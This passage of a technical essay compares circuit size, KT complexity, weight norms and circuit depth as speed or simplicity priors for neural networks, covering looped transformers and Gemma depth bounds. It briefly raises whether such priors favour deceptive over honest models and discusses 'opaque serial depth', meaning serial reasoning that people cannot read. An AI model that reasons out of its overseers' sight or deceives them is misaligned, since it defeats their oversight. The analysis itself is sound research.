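Each of the three smaller circuits uses c·t/3 gates to find and move blocks, so together they use another c·t gates, as does each level below. There are about log₃ t levels, so the total is about c·t·log₃ t gates. A run of a million steps has about 13 levels.

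Circuit depth grows with a Turing machine's serial running time. *Simple circuit simulations of classical and quantum Turing machines* (2021) converts a computation of T steps into a circuit of depth 2T, with the gates staggered like bricks in a wall.

Unrolling a program in this way roughly preserves its running time but can make its description far longer. A program stores the body of a loop once and runs it as often as necessary, but a circuit can't loop, so it needs new gates for every pass. A circuit that tests for primes by trial division, for example, needs a separate block of division gates for each divisor. The blocks are nearly identical, but a list of the circuit's gates includes all of them. Every operation the circuit performs is therefore also an entry in its description.

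But the list isn't always the shortest description. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, shows that a circuit of about T log T gates that simulates T steps of a machine has very regular wiring. Each gate's name consists of a short type and an address of log₂(8T) bits, rounded up, which is 23 bits for a million steps. A small program can turn any gate's name into the names of the gates that feed it. That program is enough to rebuild the whole circuit, and it is exponentially shorter than the list. So if T instead counts gates, T · log₂(3T²) bits are enough to describe any circuit, but this can greatly overstate the description length of a circuit that comes from a loop.

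### A table and a loop

Two made-up programs show different ways a large circuit can arise. The first stores a table of 1,048,576 random bits and, given a 20-bit address, returns the bit at that address. Random bits have no pattern that could shorten the program, so it is about as long as the table. A computer that can access any memory location directly needs about 20 steps per look-up, one for each bit of the address.

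The other program stores a step made of 1,000 gates, with depth 10, and applies it 1,000 times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. The step takes 21,500 bits to write down. The number of repetitions adds 10 bits, and the instructions for looping add a small fixed amount. Running the program takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 gate evaluations. Assume that no smaller or shallower circuit gives the same answers. We have to assume this because it is very hard to prove that a particular function needs a large circuit. Rossman and Li note that a strong enough proof for a single problem in the class NP would show that P and NP differ.

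The obvious circuit for the table uses the first bit of the address to choose between the two halves of the table, the next bit to choose between the halves of that half, and so on. Each choice takes three gates and there are 1,048,575 choices, so the circuit has about 3.1 million gates.

Sharing makes the circuit much smaller. The first 17 bits of the address divide the table into 131,072 pieces, each 8 bits long. There are only 2⁸ = 256 different ways to fill 8 bits, so most pieces are repeats. A circuit can compute all 256 possibilities once, with 828 gates, and use another 393,213 gates to choose among them, for a total of about 394,000. Oleg Lupanov used this kind of sharing in 1958 to show that a number of gates proportional to 2^n / n is enough for any table with n address bits.

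Claude Shannon had already shown in 1949 that almost no table has a much smaller circuit. *Lecture 3* (Rao, 2024) gives a simple version of the argument. There are 2^(2^n) tables with n address bits, but fewer than 2^(3s log₂ s) circuits of s gates. If s is 2^n / 3n, there are fewer circuits than tables, so some tables need more gates than that. The more careful count in Rossman and Li's notes raises the figure to 2^n / n, or about 52,000 gates for n = 20. The smallest circuit for the random table therefore almost certainly has between 52,000 and 394,000 gates.

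| | Program length | Total time | Circuit size | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random table, 20-bit address | 1,048,576 bits | about 20 steps | 52,000 to 394,000 gates | about 40 |
| Step of 1,000 gates, repeated 1,000 times | about 21,500 bits | 1,000,000 gate evaluations | 1,000,000 gates | 10,000 |

The table's program is about 49 times as long as the loop's, and the loop takes 50,000 times as long to run. Their circuit sizes differ by a factor of only 2.5 to 19. If the loop ran 200 times instead of 1,000, its circuit would have 200,000 gates, which is within the range for the table. The two circuits would then be about the same size, and you couldn't tell from the gate count alone that the table's size comes from a long program and the loop's from a long running time. Their depths would still differ, at about 40 for the table and 2,000 for the loop.

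The example needs the loop's input to be much longer than 20 bits. With a 20-bit input and a one-bit answer, a circuit could store all 1,048,576 answers using at most 394,000 gates, while running the loop would take a million. So the smallest circuit for a task reflects a program's running time only when running the program takes fewer gates than storing its answers. Jacot adds that small circuits are poor learners mainly on tasks like the loop, where running time far exceeds description length.

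### Adding length to time

Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, make the link between the two costs precise with a measure called KT. Take a function that gives a yes-or-no answer, and write its answers to all possible inputs as one long string x. A description d of x is a text from which a fixed machine can work out any single bit of x. If the machine never needs more than t steps for a bit, then

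KT(x) = the minimum over d of [ length of d + t ].

Levin's measure adds only the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. KT adds the running time itself, so it is large if either the length or the time is large. KT is about 1,048,600 for the table (1,048,576 + 20) and about 1,021,500 for the loop of 1,000 repetitions (21,500 + 1,000,000), a difference of less than 3%. Levin's measure is about 1,048,580 for the table and 21,520 for the loop, because a million steps add only 20 bits.

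Allender and colleagues prove that KT and circuit size are polynomially related, so neither exceeds a fixed power of the other, apart from some logarithmic terms. The proof uses the two conversions above. One turns a short, fast description into a circuit by building the description in as constants and unrolling the machine's t steps. The other uses a small circuit's list of gates as the description and evaluates them one at a time. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, counts this among three proven links between short descriptions and the difficulty of computing.

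The theorem's definition of size needs a small correction. A circuit that always outputs 0 needs only a constant number of connections, however many inputs it has. But a description of a string of n zeros has to specify n, which takes about log₂ n bits for infinitely many values of n. Allender and van Melkebeek's *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size* therefore counts the input gates as well as the connections.

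Even with this repair, the bounds are loose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, circuit size can be as large as the fourth power of KT, and KT can be as large as the square of circuit size. A circuit with 10,000 connections is therefore compatible with a KT between about 10 and about 100,000,000. The theorem supports the claim that circuit size depends on both description length and running time, but it can't show that a behaviour whose circuit has twice as many gates has twice the sum of the two.

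Running time matters less to circuit size when each gate can do more. Allender and colleagues also consider circuits with more powerful gates. If a gate could solve in one step a problem that normally takes exponential time, circuit size would track Levin's measure. If a gate could determine whether any given program ever stops, circuit size would track plain description length, and running time would drop out. With ordinary AND, OR and NOT gates, the penalty on time is very steep. A prior that gave each string the weight 2^(−KT) would halve the loop's weight for a single extra step, whereas the prior built on Levin's measure would halve it only after another million steps.

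### Whether circuit size belongs among speed priors

Hubinger's post *Musings on the Speed Prior* sorts speed priors into two families. One combines circuit size with circuit depth. The other combines a Turing machine's description length with its running time, taken as either the maximum over all inputs or the average over some distribution of inputs. Hubinger thus classes circuit size as a speed measure, but also says it has an implicit simplicity prior, because "the total number of logic gates is a type of description length".

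A commenter found it "pretty nonstandard" to call circuit size and depth speed priors, especially in contrast to the simplicity prior, and thought the post moved too freely between priors over circuits and priors over programs. Whether the label fits depends on the task, and it fits one of Hubinger's own examples but not another.

Hubinger warns that a strong enough penalty on circuit depth or Turing machine time leads to a look-up table that memorises everything. The warning rightly omits circuit size, because a penalty on size discourages large tables much as a simplicity prior does. The random table above takes only 20 steps and has a depth of about 40, but it needs at least 52,000 gates.

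Circuit size behaves like running time when an operation is repeated. Hubinger imagines training a model to predict spheres bouncing in a box, where most spheres only meet their close neighbours. Suppose there are 100 spheres, and each meets only the same six others during training. A program can store the collision rule once and apply it to all 4,950 pairs, and it would need extra instructions to skip the distant ones. A simplicity prior therefore favours the general program, which still works when the spheres start to mix. A circuit needs a separate copy of the rule for each pair it handles. Because 300 copies are enough to fit the training data, a penalty on circuit size favours a circuit that fails once the spheres mix.

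Hubinger leaves open whether the particular balance between length and time in circuit size would favour honest models over deceptive ones. That seems right, since gates were not defined with that question in mind.

### Whether circuit size gives a prior on its own

Hubinger sees a practical advantage in circuit size. A prior has to be normalisable, meaning that the weights of all the hypotheses have a finite sum and can be rescaled into probabilities. According to Hubinger, a prior based on Turing machine time needs an added simplicity term to be normalisable, but one based on circuit size doesn't. Circuit size would then be the only speed prior that doesn't require tuning a balance between speed and simplicity.

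The point about running time is correct for programs. Adding instructions that a program never reaches makes it longer without changing its running time, so infinitely many programs take exactly 20 steps. If the weight depends only on running time, these programs all get the same weight, and if that weight is positive, their total weight is infinite.

Circuits avoid this problem because, for a fixed set of inputs, there are only finitely many circuits of each size. But the weights still have to shrink faster than the number of circuits grows. A weight of 2^(−T), which halves with each extra gate, doesn't shrink fast enough.

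*Compacted binary trees admit a stretched exponential* (Elvey Price, Fang and Wallner, 2019) gives counts that can be used to check this. It counts graphs without loops in which each of n nodes points to two others or to a single end point, and no two nodes have the same structure beneath them. If each node is an AND gate and the end point is the input, every such graph is a circuit of n gates. There are 3 circuits with two gates, 1,119 with five and 97,608,831 with nine. If each circuit has weight 2^(−T), where T is its number of gates, the total weight is 0.75 for two gates, 35 for five and about 190,000 for nine. The number of graphs grows roughly like n! · 4^n, apart from smaller factors, and n! eventually outgrows any exponential. Dividing the weight by 1,000 for each gate would therefore only delay the growth in total weight until the circuits had a few hundred gates.

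All these AND circuits compute the same trivial function, since combining an input with itself gives the input back. Weighting each function once, by the size of its smallest circuit, gives a finite sum if the number of input bits is fixed, because there are then finitely many functions. But any other weighting would also give a finite sum, including one based on running time. If the number of input bits can vary, the sum is infinite again. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits, and each has a circuit of at most about 394,000 gates, so its weight is at least about 2^(−394,000). Their total weight is therefore more than 2^654,000, and the sum keeps growing as the number of input bits rises.

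A steeper penalty does work. Give each circuit of T gates the weight

2^(−T) · (3T²)^(−T) = 2^(−[T · log₂(3T²) + T]).

There are at most (3T²)^T circuits of size T, so their total weight is at most 2^(−T), and the sum over all sizes is at most 1. The exponent in each circuit's weight is the number of bits needed to list the circuit, plus T. The result is a simplicity prior whose descriptions are lists of gates.

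Hubinger's claim therefore holds only if the penalty is steep enough. The weight 2^(−T²) is also normalisable. Adding one gate to a circuit of 1,000 gates adds about 25 bits to the list-based penalty and 2,001 bits to the penalty from 2^(−T²). So a circuit-size prior also has a setting to tune, the steepness of its penalty.

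## Reusing weights separates description length from time

A Boolean circuit uses each gate once per input, so its size measures both its description length and its running time. Many neural networks apply the same stored weights several times to one input, and a single count can't measure both quantities in those networks.

Suppose a behaviour depends on s edges, each a single weight, and the network applies each edge once. The length of a list of these edges and the time needed to run them on their own are then both proportional to s, so an edge count measures both.

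Now suppose the s edges form a block that the network runs r times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. If it takes e bits to record an edge, then

description length ≈ e·s + log₂ r bits,

total running time ≈ r·s steps.

The product r·s is the unrolled count, which counts a reused weight once for each time the network applies it. A block of 10,000 edges, at 28 bits each (20 for the location and 8 for the value), takes 280,000 bits to describe and 10,000 steps to apply once. Looping the block 100 times adds 7 bits to the description and raises the running time to a million steps. A behaviour that uses a million different edges once each also takes a million steps, but its description takes 28 million bits.

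### Looped transformers

Some language models reuse weights in this way. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) compared a looped transformer, which runs a block of four layers eight times, with an "untied" one that has 32 different layers. Both evaluate 32 layers per pass, so they take about the same time. The looped model stores 3.22 million parameters and the untied one 25.72 million. Counting the looped model's parameters each time they are used gives about 25.8 million, close to the untied model's total.

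In the path-following task, each prompt listed the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model had to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. At the default learning rate, the looped model learned the task in all five training runs and the untied model in none. At a lower rate, the untied model succeeded in four of five runs, and at a still lower rate, each model succeeded only once. With a 32-node cycle, the untied model never got past one hop in three runs, while the looped model reached six hops in one of its three. Looping seems to make a repeated step easier to learn, though the untied model can learn it too.

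The two models also organise the work differently. On four-hop questions, simple classifiers trained on the looped model's internal activity could identify each successive node a few layers after the previous one. In the untied model that had learned the task, no node beyond the start was identifiable in the first 25 layers, and all four became identifiable between layers 26 and 30. A circuit count for the untied model might therefore be much smaller than expected from its parameter count.

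How well a model predicts ordinary text appears to depend on both counts. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models that evaluate 20 layers per token but loop their middle layers one, two, four or eight times. They treated a block looped r times as worth r^φ different blocks, so φ would be 0 if only stored weights mattered and 1 if only the unrolled count mattered. They measured φ as 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53, which makes a block looped four times worth about 1.9 blocks. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

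Description length and running time separate more clearly when storing facts is compared with reasoning from them. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes *Ouro*, a family of looped models that store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops, but answer better when the same weights run for longer. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scores 41% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four, the maximum used in training. Further loops reduce the score slightly.

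### Without loops, small weights imply a small circuit

Training commonly includes weight decay, which shrinks weights, so it matters what small weights imply about the algorithm a network runs. Two theorems give different answers because one is about networks that use each weight once and the other is about networks that loop.

Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector. The networks compute functions of real numbers, which a Boolean circuit can only approximate by working on binary digits. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes f to within an error of ε. Jacot considers functions for which

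C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ), with γ greater than 2.

Halving the error multiplies the permitted number of gates by 2^γ. Jacot calls the regime where γ > 2 "harder than Monte Carlo", because estimating an average from random samples takes a number of samples proportional to ε^(−2). For large language models, γ seems to be far above 2. Jacot estimates it at about 18 from published figures on how their errors fall with more data, so halving the error would take about 260,000 times as many gates.

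The theorem compares circuit size with a weighted sum of the network's parameters. In its simplest form the sum is

R = Σ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖, over all weights θᵢ.

The second factor is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the weight, averaged over inputs. A large weight with no effect on the output therefore adds nothing. The rigorous version of R replaces these averages with worst-case bounds and combines the layers slightly differently.

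One half of the proof turns a network with small R into a small circuit by pruning. Imagine setting most weights to zero at random and scaling up the survivors so that each weight keeps the same value on average. Write aᵢ for the i-th term of the sum R, and let λᵢ control how likely weight i is to survive. The squared error is then about Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ, and the expected number of survivors is at most Σ λᵢ. The best choice makes λᵢ proportional to aᵢ, which leaves at most

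R² / ε² weights.

If R is 10 and the permitted error is 0.1, about 10,000 weights are enough, whether the network started with a million or a billion. Each remaining weight is implemented in binary arithmetic, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of gates. This estimate ignores the combined effect of changing many weights at once. Jacot's full proof instead bounds the complexity of each neuron and adds these bounds up layer by layer. It relies on the result that, when γ is above 2, the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities, however many functions there are.

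The other half builds a network from a circuit. With bits written as −1 and 1, an AND gate becomes a minimum, an OR gate a maximum and a NOT gate a change of sign. A few neurons can compute each of these. Since a minimum or maximum passes on only one of its inputs, errors don't grow as they travel through the network, which keeps R small. Real-valued inputs need extra layers that find the grid points around the input and write them in binary. The network then runs the circuit on each point in parallel and takes a weighted average of the answers.

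The resulting bound on R doesn't use the plain number of gates. If the circuit has n₁, n₂, … gates in its successive layers, it uses

(n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + …)^(3/2),

with the gates arranged in whichever layers make this smallest. The measure favours parallel circuits. A million gates in 100 equal layers score 10 million, and the same million in 10,000 equal layers score 100 million. Depth can raise the score by at most the square root of the number of layers. (The paper has a cube root here, but its own inequality gives a square root.) This would help to tell the long loop of the previous section from the look-up table, whose plain circuit sizes are close. It would be unwise to read much into the exponent, though, since Jacot considers it a likely artefact of the proof or of how R is defined.

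Turning a parallel circuit of T gates into a network gives an R of about T, but pruning that network can produce a circuit of about T² gates. Minimising R therefore guarantees only that the circuit's gate count is no larger than about the square of the smallest possible count. If 1,000 gates are enough, the resulting circuit could still have about a million. Jacot suspects that this worst case arises only when a circuit's intermediate results are very irregular. For functions built by chaining smooth steps, the known bound is much tighter. If the hardest step has 20 inputs, the bound on the exponent γ is 23/20 times its optimal value instead of twice that value.

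R also depends on smoothness, which has little to do with length or time. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs only a tiny circuit, but a network can approximate the jump closely only by making its output very sensitive to the input, which raises R. A network could therefore have a high R because its behaviour switches abruptly, even if its algorithm is short and fast. A low R is evidence that the function both has a small circuit and varies gently.

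A residual network reuses no weights, so R, like circuit size, measures both running time and description length. Jacot's point that small circuits learn poorly on tasks like the earlier loop therefore also applies to R. Listing the loop's unrolled circuit takes 41.4 million bits, while the program takes about 21,500. The number of training examples needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to the number of bits, so a learner that searches for small circuits needs about 1,900 times as many examples as one that searches for short programs.

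### With loops, small weights imply a short program

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a cleaner theorem for looped networks. The network is a transformer block that runs repeatedly on its own output. The context grows by one blank position after each pass, which gives the network unlimited memory, and the network controls when the loop stops. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum.

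Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function, a quantity called its Kolmogorov complexity. Musat proves that, among all such networks that compute the function,

the minimum of Σ |θᵢ|^p / δ^p ≈ K / log₂ K,

where p is any fixed number of at least 1 (weight decay corresponds to p = 2). The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. Since every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, the left side is never less than the number of non-zero weights, and equals it when they are all δ or −δ. The theorem is thus close to a statement about how many non-zero weights a function needs.

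A network with n non-zero weights can be turned into a program. Neurons with no non-zero incoming weight do nothing, so the program can drop them, which leaves at most about n neurons and matrices of at most about n × n. The program lists the column of each non-zero weight, row by row, which takes about log₂ n bits per weight. The weights' values and the number of entries in each row add a constant number of bits per weight, and fixed code simulates the network. So the description length K is at most about n · log₂ n, and n can't be much smaller than K / log₂ K.

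In the other direction, Musat hides a program in the pattern of zeros in a weight matrix. A b × b matrix with k non-zero entries can have

(b² choose k) different patterns,

so choosing one pattern stores log₂ of that number of bits. The network keeps two pointers, one for the row and one for the column, and reads one entry of the matrix per pass. The pointers and the reading circuit need only about 11b extra weights. Once the network has copied the whole pattern into its context, a fixed set of weights decodes the program and runs it. As K grows, the best matrices make the reading circuit negligible, and the total approaches K / log₂ K.

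Take a program of K = 1,000,000 bits. Its logarithm is 19.93, so the leading-order answer is

1,000,000 / 19.93 ≈ 50,000 non-zero weights,

or about 20 bits per weight. The actual number at this size could be quite different, because the ratio approaches 1 slowly. With a matrix of 4,000 × 4,000, the construction uses about 117,000 weights for the pattern and 44,000 for reading it, or 161,000 before the fixed part.

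Neither reduction refers to how long the program runs. A million-bit program that stops after a thousand steps needs the same number of weights as one that runs for a trillion. The construction is slow because it makes 16 million passes to read the matrix before the program starts. By then, its unrolled count is at least 161,000 × 16,000,000, or about 2.6 trillion. In this setting the stored count measures only description length, and penalizing it does not favor faster computation.

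### Optima, random weights and training

Both theorems describe the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find. Jacot says that proving anything about training would require showing that gradient descent escapes saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum, and has only preliminary results on this. Musat's theorem covers only global optima over networks of every size. Its optimal network packs a program into the zeros of one matrix, and there is no obvious reason why training would build anything like it.

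Musat's partial results suggest that random weights in looped networks do not favour short programs. If they did, counting weight settings could replace an analysis of training. The results concern very large networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network produces no output on any input, because an output requires some internal coordinate to have one non-zero weight leading in and another leading out. With an expected 1,000 non-zero weights among a billion, the proof gives at most a 0.2% chance that the network ever emits a symbol or halts.

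Musat leaves open whether random networks with very many non-zero weights might still give a sensible prior over programs, and cites earlier work with positive findings for networks without loops. A prior that falls exponentially with the minimum norm also can't be normalised. Each non-zero weight can carry more bits as the network grows, so the number of functions grows faster than any fixed penalty per weight can offset, just as the number of circuits does with a fixed penalty per gate. The theorem therefore supports a link between the smallest norm and the simplest program, but it doesn't show that training samples from a simplicity prior.

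### Edge counts in an ordinary transformer

An ordinary transformer falls between these two cases. Each layer has its own weights, so the model reuses none of them as information moves up through the layers at one token position. But it applies the same layers at every position in the text, and again for every token it generates.

An ordinary transformer that repeats an operation at several layers must store it at each one. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models to answer questions that chain two, three or four facts in a single pass. The number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of facts. A looped model could reuse one look-up mechanism for every fact, but an ordinary model needs one at each depth where a look-up happens.

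A network that learns a mechanism at one depth doesn't automatically have it at another. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers made the lower four layers of a model share their weights with the upper four. The upper layers could then use facts that had appeared in training only in the form that the lower layers handle. This suggests that separate layers have to learn separate copies. If a 1,000-edge step occurs at four depths, the circuit has 4,000 edges, takes 4,000 multiplications and stores 4,000 weights. Here the edge count measures both running time and description length, although a clever code could shorten the description if the copies happened to be alike.

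A transformer reuses the same weights at every token position, but most edge counts ignore positions. The copying circuit that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b has about 2,300 edges and came from prompts 21 words long. Assuming one token per word, the model applies each edge 21 times, so the unrolled count is about 48,000. The figure of 2,300 counts each stored edge once, so it could stay the same for a prompt twice as long while the unrolled count doubled.

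Many of those applications probably don't matter to the answer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) lets a circuit include an edge at some positions and omit it at others. One of the paper's tasks asks GPT-2 Small to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Circuits that distinguished positions were about as faithful as circuits that didn't, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

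This method gives an unrolled count restricted to the applications that matter. Suppose a circuit uses one edge at positions 3, 7 and 11 and another only at position 12. It has four edges by this count, but the model stores two. A researcher has to merge the repeats to get a description length. Keeping them gives the running time of the extracted circuit, not of the model, because the model applies both edges at every position.

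Ignoring positions can also change which edges a circuit contains. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, adding its scores across positions can make it look unimportant. Haklay and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives something. When they prevented this cancellation, 17% of the edges in the top 1% changed, compared with about 4% when they changed only the data. An edge count that pools positions may therefore miss weights that a full description must include.

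A model can reuse weights far more when it generates text. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning and uses the same 1,000 edges for each, it stores 1,000 edges and applies them 500,000 times. The usual edge count is 1,000 whether the model uses those edges for one token or all 500. The next table shows how many edges are stored and how many times they are applied for a block of 1,000 edges.

| How the model uses the block | Edges stored | Edge applications |
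|---|---|---|
| Once, at one token position | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| As separate copies at four depths of an ordinary transformer | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| In a loop of four passes | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| At each of 20 positions in a prompt | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| For each of 500 generated tokens | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In a looped transformer, an edge count measures description length if the graph has one node for each stored component, and running time if it has a new node for each pass. Active features can likewise be counted once each or every time they activate. A behaviour that activates the same 30 features at each of 10 positions has 30 distinct features and 300 activations. The 30 is closer to a description length, and the 300 is closer to the work a machine would have to do if it could skip inactive features.

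A model that reasons in writing is therefore closer to Musat's looped network than to Jacot's residual one. Musat cites proofs that transformers that generate intermediate tokens can carry out any computation, even with constant-precision weights, and sketches how to adapt the matrix-reading construction to such transformers. For these models, the number of stored edges measures the procedure's description length but gives almost no information about its running time.

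The unrolled count gives total time, which can differ greatly from serial time. A model can process all 20 positions of a prompt in parallel, so the 20,000 applications in the table need no more layers in sequence than the 1,000 applications for one position. But the model has to generate the 500 tokens one at a time, because each pass needs the token that the previous pass produced.

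## Depth measures and how they relate to width

A depth measure needs a rule for what counts as one step in a chain. Counting layers is the obvious rule, but an attention layer does far more in sequence than a plain linear layer, and it is unclear whether a normalisation step between two layers counts as a separate layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) avoids the problem by applying circuit depth to neural networks.

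### The circuit depth of a network

Their circuits carry numbers instead of bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. If a network with S parameters computes a function f, then

depth(f) = the length of the longest path from input to output, in the shallowest circuit that computes f and has a size polynomial in S.

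"Polynomial in S" means no larger than some fixed power of S. Without a size limit, every function would be shallow, because a circuit could store the answer to every possible input in a table. Looking up an answer takes only one or two levels of gates per bit of input, but the table doubles in size with each additional bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the limit makes little difference for current transformers, whose inputs are so long that a table would be deeper than the network. This is true of a full-length prompt. Google's Gemma 3 1B reads up to 32,768 tokens, each with 2¹⁸ possible values (18 bits), so a table would need at least 590,000 levels. But a 100-token prompt has only 1,800 bits, so a table for it would need at most 3,600 levels, fewer than the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate for the network. The size limit rules this table out because it would have 2^1,800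 entries.

For a single network, a "polynomial" limit on circuit size is vague, since any finite circuit is smaller than some power of S. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a ceiling of 10²⁶ gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. The exact ceiling probably matters little, because complexity theorists doubt that a modest increase in width generally allows a large reduction in depth. But this ceiling is still large enough to allow a lookup table of every four-token prompt. A behaviour that depends on only a few words can therefore always be computed by a shallow circuit, however the network produces it.

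Very large tables would also be slow to read in practice. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* proposed counting the length of wires as well as the number of gates. A signal can reach only a volume proportional to t³ in time t, so the time to read a table of n entries grows at least as fast as the cube root of n. For a trillion entries, the cube root is 10,000, while the base-2 logarithm, which sets the circuit depth, is about 40.

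### How width enters depth

Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is usually impractical, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network's own arithmetic is one such circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. All the multiplications in a layer take one step because they can happen at once. Adding four products takes two steps because each gate adds only two numbers.

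- The first hidden layer takes 1 step to multiply and 1 to replace negative values, or 2 in total. It has nothing to add, since there is only one input.
- The second takes 1 step to multiply, 2 to add and 1 to replace negative values, or 4 in total.
- The output takes 1 step to multiply and 2 to add, or 3 in total.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Doubling the width of a layer adds one step to each sum, but a square matrix of weights becomes four times as large. The same rules give the depth of some variants:

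| Hidden layers | Weights | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 4 neurons | 24 | 9 |
| Two layers of 8 neurons | 80 | 11 |
| Two layers of 16 neurons | 288 | 13 |
| Three layers of 4 neurons | 40 | 13 |

Adding a layer of four neurons increases depth as much as making both layers four times as wide, but it adds only 16 weights instead of 264.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for four Gemma 3 models, at the longest prompt each one accepts:

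| Model | Layers | Entries in internal vectors | Depth, at most | Depth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 188 |

From the 1B model to the 27B model, the number of parameters grows about 27-fold, but the depth grows only 2.6-fold. Nearly all the extra depth comes from extra layers, because depth per layer rises by 9% while the internal vectors become 4.7 times as wide.

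The formula for a single layer explains why. Let D be the number of entries in the internal vectors, H the size of an attention head, M the width of the MLP block and T the number of tokens the layer can look back over. The depth of the layer is then at most

45 + 7 log₂ D + 2 log₂ H + log₂ M + 2 log₂ T.

For a layer of the 1B model that attends to 512 tokens, this gives 45 + 77 + 16 + 13 + 18 = 169 steps, with the logarithms rounded up. Doubling D, M and the number of heads would roughly quadruple the layer's weights but add only eight steps.

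These bounds depend on how carefully someone simplifies the circuit. The automatic calculator released by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives a bound of 5,728 for the 1B model, 28% more than the hand calculation, partly because it doesn't apply shortcuts such as folding an added constant into a sum the network already computes.

### Depth between readable tokens

The Gemma figures cover one forward pass. If the 1B model writes 500 tokens before it answers, the whole chain can be about 2.2 million steps long. To measure how much serial reasoning a model can do without people being able to read it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cut the chain wherever it passes through something readable, such as a token. They call the length of the longest remaining piece the *opaque serial depth*. For a transformer that reasons in text, this is the depth of one pass. A model that fed its internal vectors back into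 its first layer 500 times, without producing readable text, would have an opaque serial depth of up to 2.2 million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also report that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower than dense ones. The experts in a layer run in parallel, so adding more of them adds parameters without increasing depth, apart from a few steps for the router to compare them. Their calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts test model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token, and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B.

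The comparison overstates the effect of the routing. The test model has 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48. At Gemma's depth per layer, 28 layers would be about 6,600 steps deep, so the difference in layers accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. The test model also had narrower internal vectors and a prompt of 512 tokens instead of 128,000. The comparison still shows that a model can have far more parameters than another and be much shallower.

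Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling it takes 16 times as many active parameters. Gemma 3 fits this fairly well, since the fourth root of 27 is about 2.3.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception. Each of its 61 layers includes two repeated normalisations of about 100 steps each, for a total of about 12,200 steps. Each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, making it an extreme case of a long chain with almost no width. Sheffield and colleagues regard the resulting high depth as a flaw in their measure, because such a small operation can't do much hidden reasoning.

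### The depth that a behaviour uses

Gemma's depth bound limits the number of serial steps any behaviour can take in one pass, and it is the same whether the model is completing a proverb or multiplying two numbers. A particular behaviour may take far fewer steps, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector and information can pass through a layer almost unchanged. For example, a behaviour in a 60-layer network can depend on a chain of five steps.

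Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested which layers of Llama 3.1 70B build on one another. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed ten grade-school maths problems, and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Later layers changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network and much less when it was in the second, although both affected the prediction of the current token about equally. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, most layers in the second half had almost no influence.

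The second half of the model therefore seems to make many small adjustments that barely depend on one another. A width measure counts each adjustment. A depth measure based on which outputs need which others would treat them as nearly parallel, although the hardware runs the layers in order. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its depth probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. A prediction about a fact seems to need two groups of layers with different functions, and this averaging can happen within each group.

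Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. The larger model appears to spread similar work over more layers. If so, the layer count for a behaviour can be higher in a larger model even when the algorithm is no more complicated.

### Whether harder tasks use more depth

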